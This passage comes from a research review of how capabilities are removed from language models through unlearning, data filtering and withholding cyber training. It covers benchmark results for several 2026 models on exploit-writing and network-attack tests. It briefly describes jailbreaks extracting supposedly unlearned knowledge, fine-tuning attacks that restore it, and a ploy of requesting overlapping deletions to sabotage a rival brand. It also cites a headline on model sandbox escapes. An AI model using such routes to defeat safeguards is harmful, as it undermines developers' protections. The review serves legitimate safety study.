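*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* compared this method with RMU for removing biology knowledge from models with 254 million parameters. For the same rise in biology loss, this method raised the loss on retained text by roughly a hundred times as much as RMU did. The experiment did not test whether the method slows relearning. Lee and colleagues' results indirectly suggest that it might, since models whose weights they had disturbed more also took longer to relearn. But a large change in the weights does not by itself guarantee slower relearning, because swapping two units in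 a layer, along with their connections, changes many weights and leaves the network's answers exactly as they were.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a related method that repeatedly blends the weights with random starting values. After enough rounds, the weights statistically resemble those of an untrained network, so the developer must again choose between removing the capability thoroughly and keeping costs down.

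Ronchetti instead restricts which changes unlearning may make. The method runs harmless questions from the same field through the model and finds the directions that account for most of the resulting internal activity. It then blocks any change to how selected layers respond along those directions. On average, 8% of the available directions accounted for 95% of the activity from harmless questions, which leaves most directions open to unlearning.

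The protected models resisted recovery throughout Ronchetti's 100 steps of fine-tuning, but they had lost little of the capability to begin with. One version of the protection lowered Gemma-3-4B's WMDP cybersecurity score from 41.1% to 39.1% and lowered the score of another model, Granite, from 38.4% to 31.5%. Gemma thus lost about an eighth of its lead over random guessing, and Granite about half. The attack was also short compared with that of O'Brien and colleagues, who fine-tuned their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps.

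### Closed and open weights

Even shallow unlearning can be useful while the weights are closed, because an attacker has fewer ways to reach hidden knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest also giving approved researchers access to the original model.

The evidence supports unlearning only as an additional layer of protection for such models, because users can sometimes extract the knowledge with prompts alone. Deeb and Roger cite work in which handwritten jailbreaks extracted harmful information from RMU models that had withstood many automated attacks. Checking the answers may also work better than changing the weights. Kim and colleagues left the original model unchanged and added a component that checks each draft answer for forbidden facts and rewrites it if necessary. This cut leaks on indirect questions by 69.2%, about ten times the reduction RMU achieved. However, it needs a list of the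 facts to suppress, which is easier to write for fictional authors than for a field of science.

Ordinary unlearning does little to protect an open-weight model from anyone able to fine-tune it. Distilling an unlearned model is more promising, but at best it works as well as filtering the pretraining data, and an attacker with suitable text can teach a filtered model the subject for a modest sum. A developer planning an open release would therefore do better to filter the data if the danger is known before pretraining, and to distil an unlearned model if it is not.

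### Harmful abilities built from harmless knowledge

Even a method that permanently erased every chosen fact might leave the dangerous ability in place. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that a model can combine pieces of harmless knowledge into a harmful ability. In that case, the developer has no set of dangerous documents to target. For example, a model might learn from ordinary textbooks how laboratories grow cells, how genes affect proteins and how to plan an experiment, then combine this knowledge in a way that no textbook does. Removing the pieces to prevent this would also remove much of the model's knowledge of biology.

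The objection also applies to filtering and gradient routing, since both depend on labelling text as dangerous or safe. How serious it is depends on whether the ability relies more on rare facts or on reasoning. A weapons recipe may fail without one obscure detail, whereas finding flaws in software depends more on general programming skill. Li and colleagues likewise expect unlearning to be more useful in biology than in cybersecurity.

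Existing tests cannot settle whether a learned capability can be removed. Deeb and Roger's method requires facts that cannot be inferred from one another, but the parts of a skill such as programming are closely related. If a model regained that skill after retraining on some of its parts, nobody could tell whether the other parts had remained in the model or been inferred from the retrained ones.

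## Can a developer leave out a skill by not training on it?

Judging by the models Anthropic released in 2026, a developer can leave out a skill this way for a few months at most. The company avoided training Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 on hacking tasks. Opus 5 came out two months after Opus 4.8, yet it wrote a working attack on a web browser in 131 of 250 attempts, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8. The next model in the series, released that September, did at least as well on every reported hacking test as the strongest model Anthropic had released by then.

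Withholding training is simpler than filtering, gradient routing or unlearning. In post-training, developers have a model attempt tasks and reinforce what works, so they can withhold a skill by leaving out the tasks that use it. This needs no classifier or extra computation, and it should not damage anything else. However, Anthropic mentions only general cleaning and filtering of the data for Opus 5, so that data probably included a good deal about computer security.

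### The first attempt, with Opus 4.7

Anthropic's Opus models are general-purpose and open to any customer. Its Mythos models are stronger, and Anthropic limits them to vetted organisations because of their cybersecurity abilities. The first, Claude Mythos Preview, appeared on 7 April 2026. Anthropic (2026) described it as a "striking leap" on many tests over the previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human guidance, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cybersecurity part of Anthropic's report.

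One of Anthropic's tests shows the size of the leap. The model receives 50 kinds of crash in an old version of the Firefox browser and has to turn one into an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. In this test, the exploit must read a secret file and copy it elsewhere. The test includes the part of the browser that runs programs from web pages, but not the barriers that normally surround it. Each model gets five attempts at each kind of crash, or 250 in total. *Firefox 147*, another page of the same summary, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 72.4% of its attempts (181) and Opus 4.6 in 0.8% (2).

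Opus 4.7 followed nine days later. Anthropic said it had made "efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, meaning to lower them relative to its other abilities. The phrase could cover any method from leaving out practice tasks to unlearning. Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*.

Opus 4.7 is a poor test of whether such efforts work. Opus 4.6 could write almost no exploits for Firefox, so there was hardly any ability to reduce, and Opus 4.8, which came six weeks after Opus 4.7, still wrote only 22. Opus 4.7 was therefore almost certainly far behind Mythos Preview at this task, as Opus 4.6 had been. To measure the effect of the efforts, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without them.

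Anthropic was clearer about its next two models, stating in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it intentionally avoided training both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May and Opus 5 on 24 July. Between them, on 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which it described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) as the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity. Anthropic offered the same model to the public as Fable 5, with safety classifiers in front of it.

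### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Two other tests help to separate finding flaws from exploiting them. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test gives the model about 830 places to feed input into open-source programs, with no hint about where the flaws are. The model scores 0.2 if it crashes a program by causing a memory error, more if it gains some control over the memory, and 1.0 if it takes control of which instructions the program runs. Anthropic counts any score above zero as finding a flaw.

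ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley, gives the model known flaws, so it doesn't have to find them. The benchmark uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and supplies the faulty code and the patch for each. The model then has to get as far as it can through 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to running any code it chooses. Anthropic gave each model five attempts per flaw in each of two set-ups, or 410 runs per model. In the second set-up, a program prompted the model to keep trying if it gave up early.

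The table combines the scores Anthropic published alongside Opus 5 and those it published in September alongside Mythos 5.1. Anthropic switched off all safeguards for these tests.

| Test | Opus 4.8 (May) | Opus 5 (July) | Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, flaw found | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |
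| Firefox, full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 245 |

Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but wrote fewer exploits. It produced 31% as many full exploits as Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz, 59% as many on Firefox and 75% as many on ExploitBench.

Anthropic chose OSS-Fuzz to illustrate the difference when it launched Opus 5, and SecurityWeek repeated the example. But the exploit counts, 4 and 13, are small. If two models were equally able and their exploits were independent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 5% of the time. The Firefox result is much stronger evidence, because 131 and 221 successes in 250 attempts each are too far apart to be a coincidence.

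Mythos 5 may also be better than Opus 5 at finding flaws, despite their near-equal scores. Mythos 5.1 is clearly the best of the four models at writing exploits, but it found flaws slightly less often than Mythos 5 and Opus 5. These three models differ in strength yet all scored near 80%, so the remaining fifth of the targets may be too hard for any of them. A test that allowed stronger models to score higher might have shown a gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

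Anthropic also cites the Firefox test as evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, since Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 90.0%. This inference is doubtful, because both models received the crashes at the start. They earned partial credit for controlling a register, a small store of data inside the processor, which is an early step in exploiting a flaw rather than finding one.

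The partial scores better show where attempts stalled. Opus 4.8 completed 22 of the 172 attempts in which it made some progress (13%), Opus 5 completed 131 of 218 (60%), and Mythos 5 completed 221 of 225 (98%). All three could usually begin an exploit, and they differed mainly in how often they finished.

### Why exploits lagged behind

Exploiting a memory error usually takes many more steps than causing a crash. A model can find a memory error with one input that makes the program fail, and it can see the failure at once. To exploit an error in V8, it has to turn the failure into a way of reading and changing memory, escape the barrier that V8 puts around web programs, and make the computer run the model's own instructions. Modern software also shuffles its memory layout on each run, so an address that worked once may not work the next time.

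Small differences in reliability add up over such a sequence. If an exploit takes k steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, then:

chance of a full exploit = q^k

If an exploit takes ten steps, a model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time finishes 82% of its exploits, and one that succeeds 90% of the time finishes only 35%. The calculation is simplified, because in real attempts a model can go back and try again. But it shows how a model could be almost as good as another at each step and still finish far fewer exploits, without lacking any particular knowledge of hacking.

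The ExploitBench scores fit this pattern. When encouraged to continue, Mythos 5 completed an average of 10.80 of the 16 stages, only 6% more than Opus 5's 10.14, but it completed a third more exploits across both set-ups. In a separate analysis of exploit tests, Anthropic found that every model could trigger the flaws it was given, but few could build the tools for controlling memory. The next big obstacle was escaping V8's barrier.

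In ExploitGym, a larger test by researchers at several universities, models try to exploit 869 known flaws, including some in the Linux operating system. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 with two hours per flaw but, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 5*, fell further behind with six. Mythos 5 apparently made better use of the extra time, which suggests greater persistence or better planning. This comparison is less reliable than the others because each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw.

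Withheld training may also explain why a model is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Ordinary programming gives a model plenty of practice at finding faults, because debugging and code review consist largely of that, but programmers hardly ever need to take over a running program through a memory error. A company that trains a model hard on coding and leaves out hacking should therefore expect it to become good at finding flaws and remain worse at exploiting them. Mowshowitz partly credits the avoided training for the gap, and Anthropic presents it as intended.

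Both explanations predict Opus 5's scores. To tell them apart, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, only one of them on cyber tasks.

### Breaking into whole networks

Real attackers often don't need a new exploit. They get into a company's network through outdated software, careless settings or a password that somebody has used twice, and then move from one computer to the next. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on simulated networks with weaknesses of this kind, called cyber ranges. It tested early versions of Opus 5 on three of them and allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. Its findings, which Anthropic printed in full, were:

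- On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.
- On Doing Life, a similar network with basic defences such as antivirus software, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any model before it. It was less consistent in the later stages and completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models.
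- On Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, Opus 5 captured at most 3 of 5 targets. It completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 and fewer than Mythos Preview, the only model to have finished the range.

The Institute concluded that Opus 5 and the two Mythos models were similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once they were inside. Opus 5 also did better on the range The Last Ones than Mythos Preview had in the spring. According to R&D World, Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. Some of the improvement may come from changes in the test conditions.

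In Anthropic's tests, the models' scores were further apart on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack challenges built by the security company Irregular. The benchmark simulates defenders who respond and employees who may notice something wrong, whereas no defenders responded in the Institute's ranges. Across the nine challenges Anthropic used, Opus 5 solved an average of 33.7%, Mythos 5 47.0% and Opus 4.8 24.4%. With so few challenges, one or two hard ones could shift these averages considerably.

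An attack on a badly secured network depends less on writing exploits than on planning, keeping track of what has worked and not giving up. Opus 5 resembled the Mythos models in those respects, although it had no deliberate cyber training. Withholding that training may have limited its ability to write exploits, but the model could still carry out this common kind of attack.

The Institute's tests were also the only ones in that document that measured Opus 5's hacking ability and did not come from Anthropic, and they showed the smallest gap. Anthropic was selling Opus 5 to the public with looser cyber limits than it had placed on Fable 5, so it had an interest in showing that Opus 5 was less dangerous than Mythos 5. It did publish the large improvement over Opus 4.8 and the Institute's less convenient findings. Nothing suggests that its figures are wrong, but it chose which tests to emphasise.

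### Whether hacking follows from general ability

Anthropic attributes Opus 5's improvement at hacking to general gains in capability. On this account, hacking combines abilities that developers want for other purposes. To repair a large program, a model has to understand how the program handles memory, guess why it fails, test those guesses and carry on after a mistake. An attacker needs the same abilities. If so, a company cannot train a better programmer without also training a better hacker, even if it leaves hacking out of the training tasks.

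The best evidence is the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic avoided cyber training for both and charges the same price for them. In two months, the share of OSS-Fuzz targets in which the model found a flaw doubled, full exploits in Firefox rose sixfold, and full exploits in V8 went from 2 to 99. The score on Frontier-Bench, a coding test, also more than doubled, putting Opus 5 ahead of every other model. If hacking skill depended mainly on cyber training, it should have stayed roughly the same.

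The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar view after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which performed about as well as Mythos Preview in its cyber tests. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the Institute thinks attack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of progress in programming and autonomy, without explicit training. The two companies reached a similar level within weeks of each other, which fits that view but would also make sense if both had decided to train on hacking.

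How strongly Opus 5 supports the idea depends on what Anthropic counts as a cyber task. The company says it did not "deliberately" train the model on such tasks, but an exercise in finding a memory error could count as coding or security, because both programmers and attackers look for these errors. Opus 5 also learned from text generated by other AI models, which Anthropic's description of the training data does not identify. The distillation experiments showed that a new model can pick up abilities from another model's output, so if any of that text came from a model skilled at hacking, Opus 5 may have learned some of the skill.

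But general ability does not fully explain the gap in exploit-writing. On CursorBench, another coding test, Opus 5 scored within half a percent of Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5. Anthropic also judged Opus 5 and Mythos 5 comparable at AI research. If exploit-writing depended only on such abilities, Opus 5 should have written about as many exploits as Mythos 5, but on Firefox it wrote 90 fewer.

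The withheld training may account for that difference, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in other ways. Mythos 5 costs twice as much per token, which suggests a larger network, although price is only a rough guide to size. A larger model could be better at the long and unfamiliar work that exploits require. The comparison also assumes that Anthropic trained the Mythos models on hacking. If their abilities were also a by-product, as the Institute believes of recent models generally, neither model had that training, and withholding it cannot explain the gap.

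Anthropic did not optimise Sonnet 5, a less capable model from late June, for cyber tasks either. It wrote no full exploits on ExploitBench and solved 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges, far below Opus 5 on both. Opus 5 evidently differs more from Sonnet 5, which Anthropic developed under much the same policy, than it does from Mythos 5.

### How long the gap lasted

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, three weeks after Mythos 5.1. According to the company, Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded the scores of Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the Opus 5.5 system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, so the gap between the Opus and Mythos lines had disappeared on these tests. Anthropic saw no sign that either model could develop new kinds of attack.

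Anthropic may have changed its training policy between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. It stated in the summary of the Opus 5 system card that it had not trained the model specifically for cyber tasks, but the summary for Opus 5.5 contains no such statement. If the policy still held, general progress was enough for an Opus model to match the company's best hacking capabilities without deliberate training. If Anthropic had dropped the policy, it closed the gap by training the model for cyber tasks, and nobody can tell how long the gap would otherwise have lasted.

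Opus 5.5 had caught up in other fields too, and performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). This is consistent with hacking skill following from general ability, but also with the model having been trained on everything, including hacking.

The release dates allow a rough estimate of the delay. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 in general ability six weeks after Mythos 5 appeared. In exploit-writing, the Opus line caught up only with Opus 5.5, fifteen weeks after Mythos 5. The difference is about two months:

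extra delay ≈ 15 weeks − 6 weeks = 9 weeks

This estimate is crude because it relies on two releases, and a company may finish a model long before releasing it. It also attributes the whole delay to the withheld training, though the size of the models may have contributed. The Institute's ranges suggest hardly any extra delay, since they put Opus 5 about level with Mythos 5 already in July.

Two months matters in this field. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the Institute's estimate of how long leading models take to double their cyber abilities fell from eight months in November to 4.7 months in February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. At the 4.7-month rate, ability grows by about a third in nine weeks.

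Defenders can use such a delay to repair their software before more people have access to a model that can attack it. Epoch AI, a research institute, counted the serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations, drawing on companies that used Mythos Preview to check their software. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But those companies had a head start mainly because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. If anyone could have used Mythos, the Opus models' weaker exploit-writing would have added little to that head start.

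After Opus 5, Anthropic's public models depended more heavily on safeguards outside the model. The company gave Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks because of its abilities. Six days later it released Sonnet 5.5, the first model in its cheaper line to have the cyber safeguards previously reserved for its best models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5*). Three months earlier, Sonnet 5.5's predecessor could not write a single full exploit on ExploitBench.

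A gap could open again each time Anthropic improves its strongest model. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is better at finding flaws than its predecessor. An Opus model a few months behind the newest Mythos would still be better at hacking than the Mythos model that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release in April.

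## How much do related abilities suffer, and why?

Unlearning also damages subjects other than the target, and the closest ones suffer most. In one large experiment, the crudest method raised the loss on neighbouring text by about 80% as much as on the target text, and on text about other subjects by about half as much as on the target. Gentler methods do much less harm on average, but they can leave a model unable to answer a simple question about virology even when its general test scores hardly change. The most likely cause is that a network uses some of the same internal structure for related subjects, so changing one also changes the others.

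Most of this evidence concerns unlearning, which alters weights the model already uses for other subjects. Filtering can also weaken performance in adjacent subjects, simply because the model has less relevant text to learn from.

### How damage spreads from the target

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads, using 100 small targets. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew ten sets of 50 passages from each. They made a fresh copy of a model unlearn each set, then measured the damage on the passages themselves, on other passages about the same subject, and on passages about the other nine subjects. They did this with two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and three methods: gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own predictions with the target words made less likely.

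Their measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. These are the average results for Llama after gradient ascent, together with those of a separate test in which the model answered multiple-choice questions about the passages:

| Text | Perplexity after ÷ before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in accuracy |
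|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target passages | 5.20 | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 points |
| Same subject | 3.80 | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 points |
| Other subjects | 2.42 | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 points |

Perplexity rose in the same order for both models and all three methods, least on other subjects and most on the target. On the target passages, gradient ascent multiplied Qwen's perplexity by 12.85, while NPO and UNDIAL never multiplied either model's by more than 1.65. Su and colleagues ran gradient ascent without any retained text to preserve the model's other abilities, so its figures are close to a worst case. NPO and UNDIAL did less damage partly because they removed less.

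The models' answers to the questions show that they lost some usable knowledge, though less than the perplexities might suggest. Accuracy fell almost as much on other subjects as on the target's own subject, although this test covered only one model and one method.

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for weapons knowledge in *RippleBench*. They took the topics of the WMDP biology questions, retrieved up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each, and had a language model write 352,961 questions about the articles. Even highly ranked articles could be only loosely related to the topic. For the 2001 anthrax attacks, the article on the anthrax bacterium ranked third, and one on a data leak at the genetics company 23andMe ranked seventh. The team then tested versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had applied eight unlearning methods.

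Every method lowered accuracy most near the target, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance. It recovered smoothly with ELM, but TAR and GradDiff lowered it steeply at every distance. For the two methods also tested on other models, the curves looked almost the same across models, which suggests that the spread of the damage depends more on the method than on the model.

In the same experiment, the unlearned models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics. Some of this gap may be because the new questions, which were based on Wikipedia, are less specialised. But the gap suggests that a method can damage a model's knowledge of harmless subjects and still leave much of its knowledge of the dangerous one intact.

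### The collateral damage ratio

A method that barely changes a model will do little damage to anything, so a fair comparison has to take into account how much of the target it removed. Su and colleagues therefore divide one effect by the other:

collateral damage ratio = ln(perplexity after ÷ before, on other text) ÷ ln(perplexity after ÷ before, on target text)

Since the logarithm of perplexity is the loss, this is the rise in loss on the other text for each unit of rise on the target. A ratio of 0 means that the other text was unaffected, 1 means that it suffered as much as the target, and anything above 1 means that it suffered more. Applied to the averages for Llama under gradient ascent, it gives:

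same subject: ln 3.80 ÷ ln 5.20 = 1.335 ÷ 1.649 ≈ 0.81

other subjects: ln 2.42 ÷ ln 5.20 = 0.884 ÷ 1.649 ≈ 0.54

Gradient ascent was therefore barely selective in this experiment. The model got worse at predicting text in general, and its predictions of the target text worsened only somewhat more.

### Forecasting the damage before unlearning

Each of the 100 targets needed its own unlearning run, which produced a new model of about 15 gigabytes. A developer choosing between several definitions of a target would want to know which is risky before doing the runs. Su and colleagues tried to predict the damage ratio from the texts alone.

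They used a small language model to turn every passage into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lay close together. They calculated 80 features for each pair of a target set and a test set, using these vectors and simple statistics such as passage length. They then trained three standard statistical models to predict the ratio from the features. They tested the predictions on each subject's targets in turn, after training the models only on targets from the other subjects.

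The best single predictor of damage on a test set was the distance between its average vector and that of the target set. Damage was smaller when the two were further apart. It also tended to be greater when the target set was made up of long passages that resembled one another.

For Llama, the best forecasts explained 82% of the variation in the damage ratio under gradient ascent and 85% under UNDIAL. They did worst for Qwen under NPO, where they explained 53%. The paper gives conflicting figures for how well the forecasts rank pairs by risk, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. For UNDIAL, the correlation is 0.86 or more for both models in the text, but 0.59 for Llama in a table. The higher figure fits better with the 85% of variation explained.

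Forecasting saves less work than it seems to, because the statistical models were trained on 90 targets that Su and colleagues had already put through unlearning, using the same language model and method. A company that wants to remove a subject from a new model would first have to do many trial runs. The finding about distance is more useful because anyone can measure how close the text to be removed is to the text that should stay.

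### What general benchmarks miss

In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for damage that general benchmarks such as MMLU do not detect. They define a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the removed text does not contain the answer.

They searched in two ways. First, they took keywords from the removed text and had a language model write harmless questions about them. If the text explained which chemicals to mix for a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Second, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail, with the highest reward for valid questions that produced gibberish. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete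 or meaningless answer.

| Method | MMLU | Average grade, keyword questions | Keyword questions graded 1 after unlearning | Searched-out questions graded 1 after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5% → 57.4% | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 98.7% |
| Gradient ascent with retained text | 53.5% → 51.6% | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 89.4% |
| Gradient ascent with random answers | 53.5% → 51.2% | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 89.4% |
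| NPO with retained text | 53.5% → 53.6% | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 82.3% |

The 98.7% refers to 74 of 75 questions that the search had kept because the unlearned model failed them, so it shows that such questions exist, not how often a user would meet one. The keyword questions are more informative because Ko and colleagues wrote them without consulting the unlearned model. After RMU, the model could not give a usable answer to 48 of the 105 keyword questions, all of which came from the vocabulary of the removed texts. In one case, it could not explain coherently how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry.

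MMLU did not detect this partly because few of its subjects are close to the target domain, and partly because its questions are multiple choice. A model whose internal activity has been disturbed may still choose the right option but produce nonsense when it has to write a paragraph.

Another benchmark, TruthfulQA, gave misleading results. Under gradient ascent with random answers, the model's score rose from 56.0% to 60.7%, while its scores on the other three general benchmarks fell. The researchers had used the TruthfulQA questions as retained text during unlearning, so the model had already been trained on the test questions.

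Models that also process images may have similar knowledge holes. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers preliminary evidence, mostly from their responses to text. It raises the possibility that removing images of weapons would make a model worse at recognising tools or sports equipment, which look similar.

### Harmful and harmless uses of the same knowledge

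People often ask questions that span more than one subject. A doctor may ask whether Botox is suitable for migraines, and Botox is botulinum toxin, a potential weapon. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) use this example in *BLUR* to argue that many real questions belong neither to the forget set nor to the retain set.

Researchers tested prompts that combined a question about the target domain with an unrelated question, and measured how much of the original model's answer to the unrelated question reappeared in the unlearned model's reply. After a version of gradient ascent had removed knowledge of hazardous biology and computing from Zephyr-7B, the overlap was 29% when the unrelated question stood alone and 8% when it followed a hazardous one. In one example, the model gave a garbled but recognisable account of Euler's theorem when asked only about that, but none of the account appeared when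 a question about norovirus came first.

Part of that drop may occur because the model has to answer two questions at once. Hu and colleagues do not report how much the combined prompt changes the original model's answers. Their second test avoids this problem. They took MMLU questions on unrelated subjects and replaced one wrong option with a term from the removed text. In one algebra question, the new option was "Mpro", the name of a viral protein. The right answer was unchanged, and the substitution should have made the question easier. Accuracy stayed about the same after most unlearning methods, but fell from 61.0% to 49.7% after RMU. RMU evidently makes a model react to certain words, regardless of the question's subject.

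Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, looked at cases where the same concept has a good and a bad use. They assembled 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples covering 68 concepts, such as encryption, social engineering and chemical synthesis. They fine-tuned models on both halves of the pairs, then used unlearning to remove the harmful half. A language model scored the answers to harmful requests for harmfulness and the answers to harmless ones for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The difference between the two scores, called contextual separation, shows how well a model tells the two uses apart. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

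| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Both halves, then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Both halves, then SimNPO (a variant of NPO) | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Both halves, then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Both halves, then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Harmless half, plus refusals of harmful requests | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
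| Harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The model trained only on the harmless half shows that good separation is possible at this size. The best unlearning method achieved half as much separation. Training a model to refuse also beat every unlearning method, although this doesn't show whether the refusing model lacked the knowledge.

Larger models may be easier to weaken selectively. When Kale and Harris applied RMU to Qwen models, separation rose from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion. With SimNPO, it stopped rising at 7 billion.

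In some ways, the test was easier than removing weapons knowledge would be. GPT-3.5 had written the harmful answers and GPT-5 the harmless ones, so a model might have told them apart by style. The models had also learned the harmful examples in fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's experiment with invented birthdays suggests that some methods remove fine-tuned knowledge more easily than knowledge from pretraining. Kale and Harris left out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so their results mostly concern lesser harms like fraud.

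### Why neighbouring subjects suffer

A simplified calculation shows how the damage can arise. A layer of the network multiplies the vector that represents each token by a matrix of weights, W. Suppose that unlearning changes the matrix just enough to cancel its response to one target vector, t:

new W = W − W·t·tᵀ ÷ ‖t‖²

The layer now responds to t with zero. Its response to another vector n of the same length also changes, by:

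change in response to n = −cos θ × W·t

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors. If they are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and the response to n does not change. If cos θ is 0.9, the response to n shifts nine tenths as much as the response to t. Real unlearning changes several layers at once, and less neatly, but weakening one subject still affects another whenever the two produce similar internal activity.

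*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that the closer a retained example was to the target in the model's internal activity, the more the model's answer to it changed after unlearning.

Similar activity in a network usually goes with similar meaning, but not always. A network has to represent more things than it has dimensions, so it stores some of them in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* looked for pairs of people, brands and other entities whose vectors overlapped strongly in at least one layer. Removing one could damage the model's knowledge of the other even when the two had no obvious connection. The paper describes how someone who wants a chatbot to forget a competitor's brand could exploit this by asking the provider to remove other, permitted entities that overlap with it. The provider would check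 that the requested entities were gone and notice nothing wrong.

### Testing entanglement directly

Researchers had long suspected that entanglement makes unlearning more damaging, but earlier experiments varied the data or the method and kept the model the same. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* varied the model instead. In that study, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt trained six models with 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia articles. They used Selective Gradient Masking, which directs biology knowledge into a reserved part of the network, for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They left the reserved part on afterwards, because they only wanted models that differed in how separately they stored biology from everything else.

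To check that this had worked, they compared the models' internal vectors for biology articles with those for other articles. The two groups moved further apart on three statistical measures as the share of masked training grew, with the biggest jump between 40% and 60%.

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage at the same level of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the biology loss. Under both a weighted form of gradient ascent and RMU, the ordinary model suffered about four times as much damage to retained subjects as the most separated models. Under the third method, it suffered only 1.3 times as much, and the margins of error overlapped. That method pushes all the weights away from their starting values without using biology text, so it makes sense that separating biology would help it least.

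This is the best evidence so far that entanglement causes damage, since the data and the unlearning methods were the same for every model. The size of the effect is less certain. Masking also gathers biology knowledge into a small part of the network, and where that knowledge is stored may affect the damage regardless of how much it overlaps with other knowledge. Heavily masked models also start out worse at biology, as the earlier Wikipedia experiment found, so an equal rise in loss may not mean equal forgetting.

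The results were less clear for medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences, the adjacent subjects that matter most in practice. Under weighted gradient ascent, the ordinary model again suffered about four times as much damage as the separated ones. Under the method that pushes the weights away, the averages were in the expected order but the margins of error overlapped. Under RMU, the researchers found no clear order. They think their measurements may have been too coarse to show a difference, because RMU did so little damage in these small models. Nobody yet knows whether separating biology in advance would protect medicine from RMU, the most widely tested unlearning method.

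### Showing the model where the boundary lies

A developer with a finished model cannot change how it learned, so the simplest remedy is to choose better retained text. *What Should LLMs Forget* proposes giving more weight to the retained examples closest to the target, since these are most at risk.

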